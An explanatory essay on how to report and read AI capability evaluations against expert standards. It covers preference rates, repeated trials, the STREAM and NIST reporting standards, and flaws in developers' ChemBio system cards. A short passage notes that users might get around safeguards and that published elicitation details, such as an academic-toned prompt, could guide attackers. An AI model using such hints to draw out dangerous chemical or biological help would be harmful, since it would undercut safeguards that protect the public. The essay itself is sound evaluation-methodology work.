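Writing has no answer key, so Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers to compare texts. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. Each copy wrote one passage of up to 450 words in its author's style. For each author, three writers from leading American graduate writing programmes each wrote a passage from the same description of the content, which made 90 pairs. Readers chose the better passage in each pair without knowing which one the model had written.

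| How often readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| 28 readers trained in writing | 58% | 74% |
| 516 other readers with college degrees | 70% | 80% |

In a separate comparison, AI models were given only instructions and 20 sample passages. Trained readers chose the models' passages less than a third of the time on either question. Fine-tuning led trained readers to favour the AI's passages over those of trained writers.

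But the 58% is a *preference rate*, the share of comparisons that the model won, so it depends on the opponent, whereas a success rate depends on a fixed standard, such as whether an editor would publish the passage. If the model and the writers produced work of the same quality, readers would choose the model about half the time, whether the editor would publish 90% of the passages from each side or only 10%. At 10%, the model would match the writers and still fail the editor's standard in nine trials out of ten.

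A preference rate of 58% also doesn't mean that 58% of the model's passages were better. The same rate could result if 58% of readers slightly preferred every passage, or if all readers preferred 58% of the passages and rejected the rest.

The headline results of Chakrabarty and colleagues are odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than the preference rates behind them. For writing quality, trained readers' odds ratio was 1.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.02. A reader could take this to mean that they chose the model's passage nearly twice as often as the human one. But the ratio compares the odds of choosing the model with the odds of choosing the writer, and since every choice for one is a choice against the other, it equals the square of the model's odds:

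odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

where p is the preference rate. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore gives a p of 58%, and the interval becomes about 52% to 63%. The ratio of 8.16 for style corresponds to 74%.

The results for single authors need a similar correction. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the model did significantly better than the writers on quality for 21 of the 30 authors. Each of those results rests on 72 judgements that all concern one AI passage, so each fine-tuned model had only one trial. A second passage from the same model might have been much worse.

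The 30 passages together are better evidence about the method than any single passage. If a passage succeeds when readers prefer it for quality in more than half of its comparisons, 28 of the 30 succeeded (93%), though each trial used a different model and a different author. This rate mostly reflects general readers, who made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, and it was probably lower among trained readers alone.

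### What the four expert comparisons reported

The next table covers the studies that compared a fine-tuned model with specific kinds of experts or with a standard its users had set.

| Study | Field and training | Expert comparison | Tasks | Trials per task | Training seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (Bridgewater) | Finance; labels that investors had partly corrected | 80% bar; investors' own accuracy not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 84.7% |
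| Luo and colleagues | Neuroscience; journal papers | 171 neuroscientists, 63.4% | 200 | One, with no random draw | None mentioned | 86% |
| Wen and colleagues | AI research; 6,000 past comparisons | Majority of five experts, 48.9% | 45 | Two, with the order swapped | None mentioned with the results | 64.4% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary prose; each author's complete works | Three trained writers per author | 30 | One | None mentioned in the main text | Trained readers chose the model in 58% of comparisons on quality |

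All four results are above one half, but averaging them would be meaningless because they measure different things. Only BrainGPT's result also shows how often the model would get a particular question right, and only because its scoring method involves no randomness.

### Studies that repeat each task

#### Marking handwritten exams

The most useful evidence about repeated trials of fine-tuned models comes from exam marking. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text. After fine-tuning with LoRA, each model marked 291 criteria (separate items in a marking scheme) five times.

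| Fine-tuned model | Same mark in every run | Typical spread between runs | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 49.8% of criteria | 0.25 marks | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.9% | 0.32 marks | 0.790 |
| Pixtral | 36.4% | 0.30 marks | 0.862 |

The *intraclass correlation* is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between criteria and answers rather than between runs. A value of 1 would mean every run gave the same marks. All three models are above 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but according to the study, passing it doesn't make a model ready for use.

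The correlation is high because most of the disagreements were small. But small disagreements matter if the expert standard is the exact mark an examiner would give, because when a model gives the same answer two different marks, at least one must be wrong. InternVL3 gave the same mark every time on 49.8% of the criteria, so its pass^5 against any single answer key can't be higher than 49.8%, whatever its average accuracy. Pixtral's can't be higher than 36.4%.

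An exam board that accepts marks within half a mark of the examiner's could get a much higher figure from the same runs.

The study also found that the most accurate model was not the most consistent. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the variation between runs, but it wouldn't correct wrong marks. According to the study, variation between training runs requires a separate check.

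*ClinConsensus* (2026) tests a fine-tuned model on the related job of deciding whether medical answers meet physicians' criteria. On 82,500 decisions, training on physicians' judgements raised the model's agreement with one group of experts from 0.782 to 0.844, and with a second group from 0.771 to 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement. These averages don't show how often the model would make the same decision if it judged the same answer again.

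#### Diagnosing simulated patients

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran Doctorina, a medical AI system, twice on the same cases and compared it with doctors. Doctorina consists of instructions and cooperating agents built around existing language models. It is not a fine-tuned model, but the study shows how much even a second trial can add.

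Eight physicians in Poland, five specialists and three residents, each interviewed some of 150 simulated patients and gave a diagnosis. They named the reference diagnosis 57.0% of the time. Doctorina did so in 82.0% of cases in its main run and in about 81% in the other. The published rates are enough to work out how the two runs overlapped:

| Doctorina's diagnosis | Cases, out of 150 |
|---|---|
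| Right in both runs | 111 |
| Right in one run only | 22 |
| Wrong in both runs | 17 |

If Doctorina had the same chance of success on every case, about 46 cases would have had mixed results. The actual number was 22, so Doctorina falls between Model A, which may fail at any task, and Model B, which always gives the same result. Still, it misdiagnosed about one in ten of the cases in the other run that it had diagnosed correctly in the main run. Two runs aren't enough to show which of the 111 cases it would get right nearly every time.

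The second run also changed one of the conclusions. In the main run, Doctorina beat Claude Opus 5 by 8.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.3. In the second run, the lead was 6.7 points and the interval included zero. If the researchers had published only one run, whether they reported a statistically significant lead would have depended on which run they chose. Doctorina's lead over the physicians was large in both runs.

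Unmodified general models also beat the physicians, with Kimi K3 scoring 78.7% and Claude Opus 5 scoring 74.0%, so a model may not need special training to do well on this test. The cases were synthetic, and most of the researchers work for a medical AI company. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a review of 83 earlier studies, which found that AI did worse than expert physicians but not detectably differently from physicians overall.

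#### Stable averages and changing answers

*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) shows that a model's average score can stay steady across runs while its answers to individual questions change. It includes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, on two sets of clinical questions. The model answered every question five times while finding the evidence itself and five times with the evidence provided. The standard deviation of its overall score between runs was at most 0.4 points. But it gave exactly the same set of answers in all five runs on only 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the question set and how it got the evidence.

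A doctor who asked the model the same question on two different days might well get different answers, even though a developer who saw only the five overall scores would think the model was almost perfectly repeatable.

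## Writing the report and checking one

Most of the comparisons in the previous section leave out something a reader needs, such as the number of trials per task or how often experts reach the standard themselves. A report can supply all of this in a short entry for each result. Using the same order every time helps readers notice when something is missing:

1. The expert standard, who set it, and whether they set it before the trials
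2. How often experts reach the standard
3. The number of successes and the number of trials
4. The confidence interval
5. How many tasks the model always, sometimes and never completed
6. The median trial and the best trial
7. Any excluded trials, with the reasons
8. Elicitation and budget, including the number of training seeds for a fine-tuned model
9. The claim

The standard and the experts' rate come first because a 30% success rate means little without them. The report should give the number of successes and the number of trials, since "30%" could mean three out of ten or 300 out of 1,000. The claim comes last so that the writer writes down the evidence before deciding how strong a claim it supports.

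### One result written in two ways

Suppose the fine-tuned model's task is to make a slow program run faster. The standard is a score of 1.0, which matches a solution by two senior engineers. The model's ten scores are the near misses charted earlier, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, and three of them reach the standard. Twelve other engineers attempt the task once each, and five reach the standard.

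A developer could describe the result like this:

> Our fine-tuned model reaches expert level in program optimisation. It scored 1.1 on a demanding task, compared with 0.95 for the typical professional engineer.

The full entry gives a different impression.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expert standard | A score of 1.0, equal to the senior engineers' solution. The testers chose it before the first trial. |
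| Experts' own rate | 5 of 12 engineers, with one attempt each (42%; 95% interval 19% to 68%). Their median score was 0.95 and their best was 1.4. |
| Successes and trials | 3 of 10 |
| Confidence interval | 11% to 60% (95%, Wilson) |
| Spread over tasks | One task only |
| Median and best trial | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Excluded trials | One, because the test server lost power. The testers ran a replacement, as their plan required. Counting the lost trial as a failure would give 3 of 11 (27%), and counting it as a success would give 4 of 11 (36%). |
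| Elicitation and budget | Four hours and up to $20 of model use per trial, with prompts developed on other tasks. One training seed, with the checkpoint chosen on other tasks. The engineers also had four hours, but no AI tools. |
| Claim | The model can meet the expert standard on this task. The results don't show whether it does so more than half the time, or whether it is better or worse than the engineers. |

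Every number in the short version is correct, but it compares the best of the model's ten trials with the median engineer's only attempt. The engineers were slightly ahead on median score, 0.95 to 0.9, and also ahead on best score, 1.4 to 1.1.

In the short version, "reaches" leaves out the seven failures, and "program optimisation" refers to a whole field although the test had only one task. The short version also omits the uncertainty in the result. With an interval from 11% to 60%, ten more trials could easily produce one success or six.

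Some lines of the full entry matter only to certain readers. For example, a company that plans to retrain the model needs to know that the result comes from one training seed. The lost trial changes little here, but a reader can be sure of that only because the entry gives both alternatives.

A summary or press release has no room for the table. In about as many words as the misleading version, it can still report that, on one program-optimisation task, the model met the expert standard in 3 of 10 trials (95% interval 11% to 60%) and engineers met it in 5 of 12 attempts.

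When a test has many tasks, the fifth item becomes one of the most important. For Model A, the report would list no tasks as always completed, about 97 as sometimes completed, and about three as never completed. For Model B, it would list 30 as always completed and 70 as never completed.

### What STREAM requires

The most detailed reporting standard for AI tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria draw on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for giving the minimum and a full point for adding the further details. Five criteria matter most for a model that succeeds in a minority of trials.

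| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling an ability in or out | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Which scores would show this, why, and whether the testers chose them before the test |
| Performance | The most suitable summary figures, usually the mean and the maximum | The reason for choosing them |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
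| Human performance | Summary figures for the people tested | Their uncertainty, and any differences between the people's test and the model's |
| Falsification | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the testers registered this in advance |

The maximum is there because a single dangerous answer can do harm even when a model's average is unremarkable.

STREAM also gives invented passages that show how to meet each criterion. In one, a model takes a whole test ten times and averages 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best run of 68.8%. The passage concludes that the model is "sometimes capable of providing expert-level responses, though not reliably". In another, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%.

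If both passages describe the same test, a reader can work out from the figures how many of the ten runs beat the experts' average. With a standard deviation of 8.2, the squared distances of the ten runs from their mean add up to about 605. The best run contributes 462, leaving 143 for the other nine. A second run at 62% would contribute 216 by itself, so only one of the ten runs can have beaten the experts' average. "Sometimes, though not reliably" describes this fairly, but "in one run of ten" would be clearer and save the reader the arithmetic.

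The best run in the example used a slightly different prompt with a more academic tone, so it is not a repeat of the same trial and the testers should list it separately. In the other nine runs, the model never beat the experts' average. The experts' interval also implies a standard deviation of about 20 points, so more than a third of them probably scored higher than the model's best run.

Another passage says that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability in laboratory troubleshooting, but it doesn't specify which score. If that threshold applied to the ten runs above, the mean of 47.3% would be strong evidence against the ability, but the best run of 68.8% would not. A report should always say whether the testers compare the mean, the median or the best run with the threshold, because the choice can change the conclusion when a model succeeds only sometimes.

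The last example is a table of test conditions. With the standard setup, the model averages 47.3%. With a better agent program, it averages 52.6%. With that program, a larger budget and the best of five answers, it reaches 63.7%, just above the experts' 62%. Someone who saw only the last figure would think the model had overtaken the experts, although each expert took the test only once. The budget and the number of answers also change together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

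A report can earn full marks under STREAM without stating how many runs reached the expert standard. It can also leave out results for individual tasks, since STREAM encourages but does not require a chart of the full distribution. Reports on Models A and B could therefore score equally well without showing how the models differ. STREAM also assesses only how well developers report a test, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test honestly.

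### NIST's draft and the case for reliability

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary practices cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to the comment from Princeton University, the draft lists the number of trials per task as a setting that testers adjust to balance cost against uncertainty. It also recommends that they qualify their claims and consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as averages.

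The Princeton researchers support these practices but want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement. They ask for reports to include how much results vary between trials of each task. They also want NIST to warn against presenting a single run as proof that a model is reliably capable, and against assuming that a more accurate model is more reliable. Anyone making a claim about a model should also state whether it will work alone or with a person checking it.

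They also argue that NIST has already accepted the principle. Its general framework for managing AI risks treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthiness. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, which an average score from one run does not measure.

Repeated trials should be required for any claim about consistency, such as that a model usually or always succeeds, but not for every test. A tester who only wants an average over a field gets more precision from adding tasks than from repeating them, as Miller's calculations showed. Testers should be required to state plainly when they ran only one trial per task.

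The researchers also found that wrong answer keys especially distort measures of how well a model's confidence tracks whether it is right. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. After they removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, these measures improved for almost every model. The report should therefore identify who checked the tasks that the model failed.

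The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026 still links to the draft of NIST's AI 800-2, so NIST had apparently not published a final version by then. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. It uses results from 22 models on three tests to show that generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

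The International Network's guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and tests of whether a model works at a professional level, but some of its advice still applies to such tests. It recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the company that served the model and all the settings. Nobody can check a claim of three successes in ten trials without the records of all ten.

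It also tells testers to improve their prompts on different tasks from those they report, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for this tuning and the rest for the final test. A specialised test with 30 expert tasks would then have only six to nine left for the reported result, so a tester with few expert tasks would do better to tune on cheaper tasks of a similar kind.

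### How three developers' reports measured up

AI developers usually publish a *system card*, also called a model card or model report, when they release a major model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, which all three researchers had helped write. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, then all three settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

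| System card | Criteria at least partly met | Confidence interval on the virology test | Experts' score on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Yes | No |

The virology test has questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. All three companies used a version of it, but none gave both an interval for the model and a score for the experts. Readers of any one card therefore couldn't judge whether chance could explain the gap between the model and the experts.

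At least one card fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, many more than any single card met. No card met the other seven, and none included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI's system card gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the test-taker must find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden an improvement, and the card didn't warn readers that it might.

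Anthropic's card reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the answers required simple facts or detailed plans. The test was also so small that if a model answers about half the questions correctly, the 95% interval is about 32 points wide.

Expert scores can also mislead if the experts and the model took different versions of a test. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with human results on six tests and concluded that the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one, which favours the model. Reed and colleagues note this mismatch under their chart.

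These scores shouldn't be taken as a description of current system cards. The three cards are from early 2025, cover one kind of risk, and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed since then. For example, Google DeepMind's later report on Gemini 3 Pro gives the number of runs, the method and a human comparison for its RE-Bench results. Those results concern machine learning research, so they don't show that Google DeepMind has filled the gaps in its biological tests.

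### Faults a reader can find

A reader can find many faults in a report without access to the logs. The last column of the table shows how each fault changes the apparent success rate.

| Fault | What to look for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The headline gives the best run | "Reaches", "up to", or one score with no average | Too high |
| The number of trials is missing | "Succeeded three times", or a percentage alone | Usually too high |
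| The testers moved the standard after seeing the results | No dated plan, an odd cut-off, no results at nearby cut-offs | Towards the result they wanted |
| The report sets pass@k beside one human attempt | "Within five attempts" for the model only | Too high |
| An average hides tasks that the model never completes | No results for individual tasks | Too high for those tasks, too low for the others |
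| The model and the experts took different tests | Different formats, time limits or tools | Favours whoever had the easier test |
| Some trials are missing | Fewer trials than the plan called for | Usually too high |
| Elicitation was weak | No details of prompts, tools or budget, or many refusals | Too low |

In the program-optimisation example, the model's pass@5 is 92% and the engineers' success rate is 42%, but the model gets five attempts and each engineer gets only one. If five of the twelve engineers, chosen at random, each tried the task, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%, which puts the engineers ahead again.

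When a report omits the number of trials, a reader can sometimes infer it from the success rate. A rate of exactly 37.5% can't come from ten trials, because it requires a multiple of eight. If the plan called for ten, the testers may have dropped two. Three trials often produce rates of 33% or 67%. This only works for small tests, and a reader who can't work out the number should assume one trial per task until the testers say otherwise.

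Leaving out the human score is just as serious. FedScoop reports that the best models scored about 67% on DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Readers can't tell whether 67% is expert-level without knowing how chemists score on the same questions.

In a safety report, the developer may prefer a low result, so a reader should look for faults that understate the model's ability. A mean can hide the one run in ten that succeeded. Leaving safeguards on during the test can hide an ability that users would unlock by getting around them, so STREAM requires reports to list the safeguards that were active.

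The threshold can also be set too high. Suppose a developer asks its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and says it will act only if most say yes. If a quarter say yes, the result is below the threshold, but it is still substantial evidence that the model can do the job at least some of the time, because the staff know the model best. The report should give the share who said yes, how long they had used the model, and the exact question.

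### Objections to full reporting

One objection is that a long checklist could take time away from the tests, which developers often run under severe time pressure. To limit this burden, STREAM asks mainly for information that a careful tester already has. Many of its criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and it comes with a three-page template. Reed and colleagues add that developers could fix some omissions just by copying figures, such as the number of questions or the experts' score, from the paper that introduced the test.

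Repeating trials and recruiting experts cost more than writing things down. At $20 a trial, 50 trials of the program-optimisation task would cost $1,000. In one of STREAM's examples, 15 experts receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 in total before bonuses. Smaller organisations may be unable to afford this for every test. STREAM lets them leave out a human comparison if they explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score. The International Network advises doing a small trial run first, and acknowledges that what testers with little money should prioritise is still an open question.

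So the objection gives some reason not to require many trials and large groups of experts, but almost no reason to leave out how many there were. A tester who could run only one trial per task can easily report that, and readers can then take it into account when judging the result.

Another objection is that full reports could help people misuse a model. This is a real concern when describing elicitation. An attacker would learn what kind of prompt to try from the STREAM example in which the best run came from a more academic prompt. Example questions can also reveal dangerous details. The counts, the interval and the experts' success rate carry much less risk, since an attacker who reads that a model succeeded in three of ten trials learns little except that it is worth trying again.

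STREAM recommends that the developer remove sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. Reed and colleagues treated such a statement as meeting the criterion. This protects dangerous details, but readers have to trust the third party instead of checking for themselves. The statement is more useful if the third party specifies what it examined, as in "We compared the reported counts with the logs of all ten trials," rather than writing only a vague "we reviewed the evaluation."

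Labelling each claim by who checked it would also help. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose three levels for AI agents at banks and similar firms. At the lowest, a firm asserts from its own records that its agent is reliable. At the next, it tests the agent in the environment where the agent will work. At the highest, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. Each claim also has an expiry date and a list of changes that would cancel it, such as a new version of the model. The proposal is a working draft, but the expiry date would suit any entry for a fine-tuned model that its developer plans to retrain.

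The remaining objection is that nobody will read the whole report. A system card may cover dozens of tests, and addressing 28 criteria for each would make the few results that matter hard to find. STREAM adds to the length by counting only information in the report itself, even if a linked paper gives the details, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. But it lets developers state details shared by all their tests just once.

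Most of the problem goes away if the report presents results at three levels of detail. The summary gives one sentence per main result, with the counts for the model and the experts. The body gives the nine-item entry, and an appendix or data file lists the scores of every trial. A buyer may read only the summary, and someone who doubts the headline claim can count the successes in the trial scores.
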